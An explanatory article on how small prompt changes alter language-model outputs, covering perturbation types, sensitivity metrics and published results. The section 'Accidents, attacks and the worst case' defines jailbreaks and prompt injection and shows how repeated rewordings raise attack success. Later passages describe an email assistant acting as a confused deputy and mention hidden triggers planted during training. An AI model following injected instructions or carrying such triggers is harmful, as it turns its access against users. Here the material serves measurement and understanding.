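# How Easily Language Models Are Confused by Changes to Their Input, and the Security Risks That Follow

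## What does it mean for a language model to be confused by its input?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding tools and automated assistants use LLMs. People direct them with a prompt, an input usually written in ordinary language, so the same request can be worded in many ways. A typo or slight rewording usually doesn't change a person's answer to a question, but it may cause a language model to give a different answer, reply in another language, or refuse a request it accepted a moment earlier.

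*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sorted questions by the kind of thing each one asks about. Adding an article ("a" or "the") to the description of one category changed the model's answer. A programmer might never find the cause, because a software library assembles the prompt out of sight. This behaviour can be called "confusion", but the word covers several different failures, and telling them apart requires more specific terms.

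### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text: a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark. A misspelling can therefore alter the token sequence by more than the one letter that a reader notices. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, set out how the steps combine. For a text of three tokens the probability is

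P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂),

where the bar means "given". Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a different choice early on can send the rest of the answer down another path.

The system still has to pick a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling makes a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero the system should always pick the most probable token, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically", for reasons explained below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.55 and "Toronto" 0.45. If a rewording reverses those figures, greedy decoding switches from producing "Ottawa" on every run to producing "Toronto" on every run, although the distribution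 has changed only slightly.

Applications usually place a user's words in a prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout around a particular question or document. For example, a template might consist of "Question:", a line break, the question, and then "Answer:". Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that templates typically had a greater influence on the model's raw token scores than the questions inside them.

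### What a perturbation leaves unchanged

A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to a model's input that should not change the correct response. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what must stay constant across variants of a prompt in an experiment: the task or grading rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. If the original prompt allows a paragraph and the variant demands one word, a shorter answer shows that the model followed the instruction, not that it was confused.

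Most perturbations that researchers study preserve the meaning of the request. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the meaning of a question from the tokens that express it. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" use different tokens but have the same meaning, and the answer should depend only on the meaning.

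The table below shows one request, "Please summarize the following text, focusing on the key information", changed at seven levels. The character, word, paraphrase and irrelevant-addition examples come from Chen, Gong and colleagues.

| Level | The change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "focusing" becomes "focusingg" | The summary |
| Word | "summarize" becomes "outline" | The main points, if the two words mean the same here |
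| Layout | A line break separates the request from the text, where a space did before | The summary |
| Paraphrase | "Provide a brief summary of the key information from the following text" | The summary |
| Language | The same request in French | The content; the language of the reply may properly follow the request |
| Irrelevant addition | A stray "true." after the request | The summary |
| Instruction-like text inside a document | The text is a letter whose footer asks readers to think before printing it | The task: the model still summarizes the letter |

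The edit in the word-level row may change what the prompt asks for. Chen, Gong and colleagues note that "outline" subtly shifts the emphasis of the task, and a model that returns a list of headings has arguably done what the prompt asked. Every measurement of a model's sensitivity therefore depends on someone's judgment that two prompts mean the same thing. The footer, by contrast, adds real content to the document. It is phrased as a command, and the model has to treat that command as material to process.

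### Sensitivity, uncertainty, error and chance

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output varies across prompts that mean the same. Output uncertainty is how spread out the possible answers are for one fixed prompt. The usual gauge of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A model that always gives one answer has an entropy of 0 bits; two equally likely answers make 1 bit, and four make 2. A split of 90 to 10 comes to about 0.47, since one answer dominates. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. For free text, someone must also decide which answers count as the same. "The United States" and "USA" are two strings with one meaning, an example that Cox and colleagues use to explain semantic entropy, a version of the measure that groups answers by meaning before adding up.

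Sensitivity and uncertainty are easy to confuse because both produce a mixture of answers. For example, model A might answer "yes" half the time under either of two wordings of a yes-or-no question, while model B always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other. When the answers are pooled across wordings, each model shows an even split, or 1 bit of entropy, but only model B is sensitive to the wording. Cox and colleagues separate the two by dividing total uncertainty into sampling uncertainty, the average spread of answers within each wording, and paraphrase uncertainty, the spread between wordings. Model A's 1 bit is all sampling uncertainty, and model B's is all paraphrase uncertainty. Errica and colleagues likewise treat output uncertainty as "orthogonal" to sensitivity.

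An ordinary error is a wrong answer, whatever the cause. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) distinguishes errors that mainly reflect missing, outdated or inaccessible knowledge from cases in which a model answers the original question correctly and then fails on a paraphrase. The latter suggests that the model may have the relevant fact but fail to produce it reliably, though nobody has a direct test of whether a model "knows" something. Unlike an error, sensitivity can be detected without the right answer, by comparing outputs, and Errica and colleagues point out that it need not track accuracy.

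A model can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. A model asked for the capital of Canada may answer "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa", because "Canada" and "Toronto" occur together so often in its training text. If it gives that answer to every wording of the question on every run, its sensitivity and entropy are both zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each question that a model got wrong at temperature zero, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. On a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A detector based on semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on self-consistent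 errors, or worse, as one would expect, because it looks for disagreement between answers. The experiment used only one wording per question, so it shows that these errors are stable across runs but doesn't test whether they are stable across paraphrases.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied whether a model's later judgments match its own earlier output, for example whether it accepts its own example of a concept as a valid one. Among the ten models tested, the more consistent ones also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had validated. This association comes from one medical setting and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does make consistency a poor stand-in for reliability.

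That leaves chance, the variation between runs of the same prompt. Sampling produces this variation by design, but it persists at temperature zero. A common explanation is that graphics processors do arithmetic in parallel and round the results slightly differently depending on which part finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, calls this explanation incomplete because the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical results down to the last bit. The post's main finding, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies with the server's load. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences significantly affected token probabilities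 between about 0.2 and 0.8 but had hardly any effect near 0 or 1, so the model's choice of token changes mainly when the leading candidates are close in probability.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared the effects of repeating and rewording prompts by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models. The score was the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24 when the prompt stayed identical and 0.57 when it was varied with synonyms or light rephrasing. For llama3.1-8b, the scores were 0.09 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text in both conditions, so the effect of rewording could not be distinguished from random variation. The study is small, and its score counts any change of wording as a difference, even if the meaning is the same. Still,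 it shows why an experimenter learns very little from running the original and reworded prompts once each, since outputs can differ even when the prompt is unchanged.

How much chance matters depends on what one measures. In creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated runs of one model. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounts for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. *Brittlebench* (2026), a robustness test, splits variation in correctness into the difficulty of the item, the effect of the perturbation and run-to-run variability. The version behind its main results has no separate term for run-to-run variability, so its figure for prompts is an upper bound. Users cannot always reduce the randomness. For example, they could not set GPT-5's temperature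 at the time of the experiments in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Three runs of one task in that study each had a success rate near 96%, so the overall score can stay stable even when individual outputs vary.

### Accidents, attacks and the worst case

Most perturbations are accidents. People mistype, paste in an extra space, write in a second language or rename a label in a program. The model's average behaviour matters to them because they try only one wording. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so good average behaviour does not rule out a successful attack. Suppose that 1% of rewordings get a forbidden answer out of a model and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attack success rate is then 1% per attempt but about 63% per targeted request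 when each request gets 100 attempts, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was measured. Real attackers may do better because they can learn from each failure.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which even high-performing open models did substantially worse under their least favourable prompts. Those prompts were often impossible to predict, so a developer who tests a few sensible phrasings may never find them.

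Attackers often want to get past a safeguard, which is training or a separate filter that should stop a model from giving harmful output. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content, such as a web page or an email, that a model follows as an instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs user-supplied data as code. Chen, Gong and colleagues write that a jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a harmless one, while prompt injection disguises input as instructions from the system. They use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include text that the user types directly.

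### Several meanings of "confusion", and two of "typology"

*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "confused" to mean language confusion, in which a model responds in a language that the user did not ask for and that does not fit the context. For example, a model might receive a question in Arabic and reply partly in English. The paper's evidence concerns the language of the output, so it does not show that typos or paraphrases easily mislead models.

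Other researchers use the word for other failures. "Semantic confusion" can mean inconsistent refusal, in which a model refuses one wording of a request but accepts another with the same intent. Instruction-data confusion occurs when a model treats supplied material as a command, as when it follows an instruction in the footer of a letter it should summarize. In computer security, "confused deputy" has long meant a program that is induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. An AI assistant with access to a mailbox can become one if it follows instructions in a stranger's email.

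"Typology" also has two meanings here. In the subtitle of Chen, Li and colleagues' paper, "typological analysis" refers to linguistic typology, the classification of human languages by features such as whether the verb comes before or after the subject, or which meanings share a word. They use it to study whether models mix up languages that resemble each other. A typology of risks classifies failures and harms. The survey by Chen, Gong and colleagues, for example, lists robustness to input perturbations as a property of the model, and robustness to safeguard bypass as a property of the whole system around it.

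## How is sensitivity to small changes measured?

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by writing several versions of a prompt that should all get the same response, running a model on each version, and summarizing the differences in a number. The number depends on whether they compare the answers, the correctness of the answers, or the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. It also depends on whether they average over the versions or look for the worst one.

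### Changes in the predicted class

The simplest task to measure is classification, in which the model picks one label from a fixed list. Errica and colleagues define two metrics for it, called sensitivity and consistency. Let p(y | x) be the average probability, across paraphrases of the instruction, that the model puts input x in class y. If the model gives one fixed answer per paraphrase, this is simply the share of paraphrases that lead to class y. With K classes, the sensitivity for that input is

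S(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln K.

The numerator is entropy, and ln K is its largest possible value with K classes. The result therefore ranges from 0, when every paraphrase leads to the same class, to 1, when all classes come up equally often. The model's overall score is the average over inputs, and it can be computed without knowing the correct classes.

Consistency compares two inputs, x and x′, that belong to the same class:

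Consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|.

The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This metric needs labels that identify which two inputs belong together.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer messages into complaints, questions and orders. The company tries ten paraphrases of the instruction on two complaints. The counts below are invented.

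| | "Complaint" | "Question" | "Order" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second message | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

For the first message the entropy is 0.802, and dividing by ln 3, or 1.099, gives 0.73. The result is this high even though seven of the ten paraphrases agree, because entropy rises quickly once a few answers differ. It doesn't mean that the answer changes 73% of the time. The distance between the two rows is half the sum of the differences in their proportions (0.2, 0.1 and 0.1), which is 0.2. The consistency is 1 minus this distance, or 0.8.

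A poor classifier can still have high consistency. A model that puts everything in one class has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1. A model that guesses at random has a sensitivity near 1, but its consistency is also near 1, because every input gets the same even mixture of classes. Errica and colleagues therefore recommend reading sensitivity and consistency together. If a model is sensitive but consistent, rewording causes similar mistakes throughout a class, and a better prompt may fix many of them at once. If it is sensitive and inconsistent, the mistakes differ from input to input, and the problem may be the model itself.

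If a model samples its answers at random, the sensitivity formula also counts the model's output uncertainty as sensitivity. Errica and colleagues removed most of this effect by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed.

The experiment used 30 wordings of each task description, including the original, on five English classification datasets. It tested versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that were current in 2024, so the scores don't describe today's systems. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a simple one that listed the classes, a detailed one that also described them, and one that added an example of each class to the simple prompt. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, averaged over the wordings.

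| Model and task | Prompt | Sensitivity | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral on CB: does a text support a claim, contradict it or do neither? | Simple | .203 | .625 | .672 |
| | With class descriptions | .013 | .695 | .788 |
| | With examples | .017 | .600 | .652 |
| Llama 3 on RTE: does one statement follow from another? | Simple | .157 | .701 | .569 |
| | With class descriptions | .213 | .727 | .509 |
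| | With examples | .048 | .755 | .818 |
| Llama 3 on WoS: which academic field does a text belong to? | Simple | .043 | .479 | .627 |
| | With class descriptions | .034 | .480 | .623 |
| | With examples | .030 | .468 | .580 |

Describing the classes made Mixtral much less sensitive on CB but made Llama 3 more sensitive on RTE, so advice to describe them can help or hurt. Giving Llama 3 examples on WoS made it slightly less sensitive but also less accurate. Its low sensitivity meant that it made many of the same mistakes however the prompt was worded.

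The fall from .203 to .013 may be smaller than it looks. The paper's appendix gives a standard deviation of .188 for the second score, but numbers between 0 and 1 that average .013 cannot have a standard deviation above about .11. The score of .017 has the same problem. Unless those deviations measure something other than variation between inputs, either the scores or the deviations are misprinted.

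The metrics can also help a developer find out what is wrong with a prompt. In TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they require, Errica and colleagues found that the ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for dates. The prompt had not said which class dates belonged to. After the researchers added a sentence assigning them to the "Number" class, correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Llama 3 also misclassified "What color is indigo?" under all 30 wordings of the prompt. Sensitivity can miss such an error, because it is zero if the model always picks the same wrong class. Consistency revealed the problem by comparing the question with others in its class, and after the researchers added one more sentence to the prompt, Llama 3 classified the question correctly under all 30 wordings.

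Both metrics work only for classification, and their results depend on which paraphrases the researcher uses. Errica and colleagues used paraphrases written by language models, and they acknowledge that such a sample may be biased. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* describes both metrics in its review of earlier work.

### Changes in accuracy

A researcher who has the correct answers can compare accuracy across prompts instead. FormatSpread, a tool introduced by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, does this for layouts. Its main output is the performance spread:

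Spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy,

taken over a set of equivalent layouts. The tool generates them from a set of rules that vary the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering while keeping the words the same. This avoids most arguments about whether two prompts mean the same thing. The effects can still be very large. In one task, which asks what type of stereotype a passage contains, replacing the colon after the words "passage" and "answer" with a space raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

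Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations. FormatSpread reduces this number with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of tests among options of unknown quality. It estimates each layout's accuracy and the uncertainty around it, draws a random value from each estimate, and tests the layout with the highest value on the next batch of questions. This favors promising layouts but still tests uncertain ones. Half the evaluations go to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, the method came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing them equally among the layouts came within 4 points.

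Across 53 tasks, several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models had a median spread of 7.5 points over ten randomly chosen layouts. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. These medians are not directly comparable, because testing more layouts can only widen the spread or leave it unchanged, so a spread from a small sample is a lower bound. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks.

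The choice of layout can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model won by at least 2 points in a different layout. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare models report the range of scores across layouts. They accept that a single layout can be enough for a developer who controls the prompt and has found a layout that works.

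The same calculation, the best score minus the worst, can measure sensitivity to paraphrasing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), citing work by Cao and colleagues, reports a gap of 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with its worst prompt.

Another approach measures how much accuracy a model loses relative to where it started. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, call this the performance drop rate:

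PDR = 1 − (score with the changed prompt / score with the original prompt).

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.25, while a fall from 40% to 20% gives 0.5, although both models lose 20 points. If the changed prompt improves the score, the PDR is negative. The ratio lets researchers combine results from tasks with different scoring systems, such as translation and classification, but it makes a modest absolute loss look severe when the original score was low.

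PromptRobust uses seven methods to produce changes that resemble typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions and the phrasing of non-native speakers. The methods are meant to find changes that cause as many errors as possible, so the benchmark's averages reflect something closer to a bad case than to an ordinary typo. The two methods that replaced words cut performance by 31% and 33% on average, the two that altered characters by 17% and 21%, and the two that added irrelevant text by 11% and 12%. Among the six models that did well enough on unchanged prompts to be worth attacking, the average drop ranged from 69% for Vicuna-13B to 8% for GPT-4 and Google's UL2.

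Three features of the experiment may have skewed these numbers. Producing one damaging prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, which was too expensive with GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on prompts that had damaged ChatGPT. They warn that GPT-4's good result may partly reflect how poorly such prompts transfer between models. They also attacked only the three best-performing prompts of each type. Those prompts may have scored well partly by luck, so even a harmless rewording could lower their scores. In a human check, at least 85% of people found the changed prompts acceptable, but some of the changes may still have altered the task.

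Spread and PDR share a more basic problem: they compare totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a reworded prompt fixes ten answers and breaks ten others, accuracy stays the same. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, address this by comparing results for each question separately. Their PromptSensiScore, or PSS, starts with

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / number of pairs,

where the sum runs over every pair of prompts for one question, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PSS is the average of S over all the questions. It gives the chance that two different prompts, picked at random for the same question, produce one correct and one incorrect answer.

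If a model answers a question correctly under k of n prompts, then k(n − k) pairs of prompts disagree. Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts per question, or 66 pairs. One failure gives a PSS of 11/66, or 0.17, and an even split gives the highest possible score, 36/66, or 0.55. They generally consider a model with a PSS below 0.1 highly robust. A model near that threshold can still be fairly unstable, since it would score 0.1 if six out of every ten questions failed under one of the 12 prompts.

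The eight models in the main experiment ranked differently by sensitivity from task to task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was stable on a set of common-sense questions but the most sensitive model on mathematics problems. Llama3-70B-Instruct had the lowest average PSS over the four datasets, meaning it was the least sensitive, but some small models also did well, and Qwen models of very different sizes had similar scores. In the tests that added worked examples to the prompt, the first example reduced PSS and further examples helped less.

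PSS also works for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. A second language model rates each response from 0 to 1, and this rating replaces Y. However, any inconsistency in the ratings will count as sensitivity in the model under test.

### Changes in probability

Even a question-by-question comparison of correctness misses some changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer to ten paraphrases of a question and a model that gives ten different wrong answers both have zero accuracy under every prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) make this objection to accuracy-based metrics in *POSIX* and propose comparing probabilities instead. Their index measures how much the probability of a response changes when a different prompt with the same intent replaces the one that produced it.

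For one question with N prompts, let yⱼ be the response to prompt xⱼ and Lⱼ its length in tokens. The index is

ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |ln [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|.

The fraction inside the logarithm compares the probability of the same response under two prompts. The absolute value of the logarithm is the same whether the probability doubles or halves, and dividing by Lⱼ keeps long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a dataset.

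Suppose that two wordings of a question both produce the one-token answer "Ottawa", with a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.45 under the second. Each comparison contributes ln 2, so ψ is about 0.69. Errica and colleagues' sensitivity, which is calculated from the answers themselves, would be 0. Whether the drop in probability matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who sees only the answer would notice no difference, but under the second wording, a further small change or random sampling is more likely to produce a different city.

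Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. They wrote 20 misspelled versions, 20 changes of template and 20 paraphrases of each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7b scored 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. If the logarithms are natural, changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability of a response by about three per token, while spelling errors changed it by about 9%. On open-ended requests the differences were much smaller, and paraphrases had the largest effect at 0.25. The kind of change that matters most therefore depends on the task, which a single sensitivity score for a model would hide.

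Adding one example to the prompt reduced the template score of Mistral-7B from 1.22 to 0.20, but the score of the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. Neither larger models nor instruction-trained models were reliably less sensitive.

POSIX doesn't require correct answers, but it requires the probability of a given response under a given prompt. Companies that offer models over the internet don't always provide this. Sclar and colleagues, for example, had to switch to another scoring method for GPT-3.5 because they could not see its full output scores. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of prompts. With 21 prompts per question, as in this experiment, checking each response against the 20 other prompts takes 420 comparisons per question. Because POSIX uses the probability of exact strings, two responses with the same meaning but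 different words can raise the score.

There is some evidence that measurements of probability correlate with measurements of visible behaviour. Liu and Chu derived an upper limit on how much a rewording can change the log probability of the next token, and this limit correlated strongly with PSS. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures changes in how parts of an input jointly affect the output, and reports that this measure agrees with the share of unchanged answers across 50 open models. Measurements that correlate across models or prompts can still disagree in individual cases.

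### Choosing between the metrics

The table compares what each metric requires and what it can fail to detect. The run counts come from the original experiments, and a researcher could use more or fewer.

| Metric | Labels? | Token probabilities? | Runs | Average or worst case? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | No | No | 30 per input | Average over inputs | Stable mistakes; anything outside classification |
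| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Yes | No | The same 30 | Average over pairs of inputs | Mistakes shared by a whole class |
| Performance spread (FormatSpread) | Yes | Optional | 40,000 evaluations per task for 320 layouts | Best minus worst | Changes that cancel out; how common bad layouts are |
| PromptSensiScore | Yes, or ratings from another model | No | 12 per question | Average over pairs of prompts | Switches from one wrong answer to another |
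| POSIX | No | Yes | 21 responses and 420 probability comparisons per question | Average over pairs of prompts | Correctness; whether the visible answer changed |
| Performance drop rate (PromptRobust) | Yes | No | About 100 passes through a dataset per damaging prompt | Average over deliberately damaging changes | Changes that cancel out; the size of the original score |

Researchers use separate metrics for other kinds of confusion, such as Language Confusion Entropy for replies in the wrong language and refusal metrics for requests that a model accepts in only one wording.

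The metrics can disagree about which of two models is more stable because they overlook different things. In a constructed example, two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions at temperature zero, in two layouts. Model C answers questions 1 to 60 correctly in the first layout and questions 41 to 100 in the second. Model D answers questions 1 to 80 correctly in the first layout and questions 1 to 60 in the second.

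| | Model C | Model D | More stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first layout | 60% | 80% | |
| Accuracy in the second layout | 60% | 60% | |
| Questions whose answer changes | 80 | 20 | |
| Performance spread | 0 points | 20 points | C |
| Performance drop rate, with the first layout as the original | 0 | 0.25 | C |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.80 | 0.20 | D |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.20 | D |

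Model C has a perfect score on the two metrics that compare total accuracy, yet four out of five of its answers depend on the layout. The spread is a reasonable metric for someone who only wants to know how a benchmark result would change with another layout. But for a person who asks one question and acts on the answer, model D is more predictable. It is also at least as accurate as model C in both layouts, which can't be determined from the spread or the drop rate.

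Measured sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Some tests accept only a particular string, so a correct answer that is worded differently counts as an error. Others use the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, rather than its written response. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to template changes than earlier work suggested.

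Results from FormatSpread support part of this argument. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single changes to a layout moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead checked whether the correct option was the most probable, 11% did. The first rule, which is stricter, produced about twice as many large effects, but many remained under the second, which Hua and colleagues also criticize. Zhuo and colleagues tried to limit the problem on mathematics questions by having a language model extract the final answer from each response before marking it.

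Whether a formatting failure should count as sensitivity depends on how the output will be used. If a person will read it, a test that accepts "B" but rejects "The answer is B" exaggerates the problem, because the reader will understand both. The failure should count if the output goes to a program that accepts only a single letter, since that program will fail on the longer reply.

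## How much do answers change in practice?

Published effects range from a few percentage points to a near-total reversal of a model's answers. The size of the effect depends on the task, the kind of change, and how answers are scored, though researchers disagree about how much scoring matters.

The experiments below mostly tested models from 2023 to 2025, many of them small. None of the named models is a frontier model released in 2026, so the figures can't be read as estimates for current models.

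They also concern changes that an ordinary user might make or overlook. The PhD thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses the similar phrase "input sequence variations" for prompt injection, hidden triggers planted during training, and attacks on AI systems that use tools. Success rates for such attacks don't measure how often a typo or a paraphrase changes an answer.

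### Reworded questions and instructions

Rewording could cause harm in medicine, where two doctors may describe the same patient differently. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* compares GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medical text on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions. Each model received original questions, questions with medical terms replaced by synonyms (such as "pyrexia" for "fever"), and questions with a changed sentence structure. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models.

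| Measure | Original | Synonyms | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 98.1–99.4% | 95.7–96.3% | 93.2–94.8% |
| Valid responses that followed the instructions | 97.5–99.3% | 94.9–96.7% | 90.1–95.3% |
| Similarity to the reference answer (BERTScore, out of 100) | 89.1–95.9 | 86.1–93.3 | 83.7–90.5 |

Changing the structure hurt performance more than replacing words did, but the drops were modest compared with the wrong dosages and missed findings the paper warns about. Some of the earlier medical experiments it reviews also showed mild effects. Reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%, and changing three characters did not change its score on another clinical test.

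No measure in the table clearly tracks diagnostic accuracy. One worked example concerns a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original prompt, the model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the requested output format. With synonyms, it made the same diagnosis but renamed the fields, which could break a program that reads the output. With a changed structure, it diagnosed pulmonary edema instead. In the example, this wrong diagnosis counts as an invalid response, but the formal definition of the response rate doesn't mention correctness. We therefore can't tell from the table how many of the lost responses were dangerous and how many were merely malformed. The response rates for BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are also hard to interpret, because these models were designed to represent text rather than write it.

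Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied rewording on a much larger scale. They took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, stories and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in ten ways. Two versions restructured the sentences, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style (for example, to that of a legal contract), two made the wording vaguer, and two added typos and messy spacing. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

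In a follow-up experiment with six kinds of task, the standard deviation of the grades for ordinary prompts ranged from 8.7 points for health questions to 14.2 for logic puzzles. These numbers probably overstate how much the usefulness of the answers varied. The grading model saw all 11 answers to an instruction together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different grades even for subtle differences. This helps to rank answers, but it also spreads out the grades of answers that a user might find equally good. Each prompt received only one answer, so the spread also includes variation that would have appeared even if the prompt had stayed the same. A vaguer instruction may also permit a different answer, in which case a lower grade doesn't mean that the wording confused the model.

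The main result relates an instruction's average grade to the standard deviation across its 11 versions:

average grade = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

Instructions with steady grades thus tended to have high grades. The standard deviation accounts for 70% of the variation in the averages, and Xie and colleagues call the relationship a scaling law. But a single failure can produce such a pattern, even if nothing about the wording improves both quality and stability. If ten answers get 90 and one gets 40, the average falls from 90 to about 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 14.

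The same study looked for words and short phrases that distinguish the best instructions. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" appeared more often in instructions with high and steady grades. However, instructions that contain "algorithm" also ask for different things, so the word may simply mark tasks that Qwen-plus did well. It is also unclear which prompts the chart of these words describes, because its heading refers to high-sensitivity prompts and its caption to robust ones.

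Xie and colleagues then tested the idea by adding technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. The standard deviation of the grades fell by 23% to 53% across all six kinds of task, but average grades also fell for creative writing and health. In one example, a request to sort a list became a request to use a particular sorting method. The new prompt asks for something narrower, which leaves less room for variation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing single words with synonyms.

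### Questions about images and videos

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested eight open models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which accept images or video as well as text. It combined multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks with 61 kinds of prompt, without changing the questions, options or pictures. Accuracy differed by up to 15% for some prompts and models. Chance explains little of this for the open models, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points over three runs on one benchmark.

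The choice of prompt can determine how two models compare. On MMMU-Pro, a test with questions from 30 academic subjects, the open model InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.3% and GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt, which asks directly for the option letter. Their average scores across prompts, excluding the highest and lowest tenth of results, were 57.9% and 57.8%. GPT-4o did better when it could reason before answering.

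The prompts do cause that difference, but much of it falls outside prompt sensitivity as defined earlier, because the prompts don't all request the same behaviour. Some ask for step-by-step reasoning and others forbid explanations. Some suggest that a particular option has a 25% chance of being correct. One tells the model to act as a careless student who often makes mistakes. A model that follows this instruction should do badly, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about half as accurate with it as with the simplest prompt.

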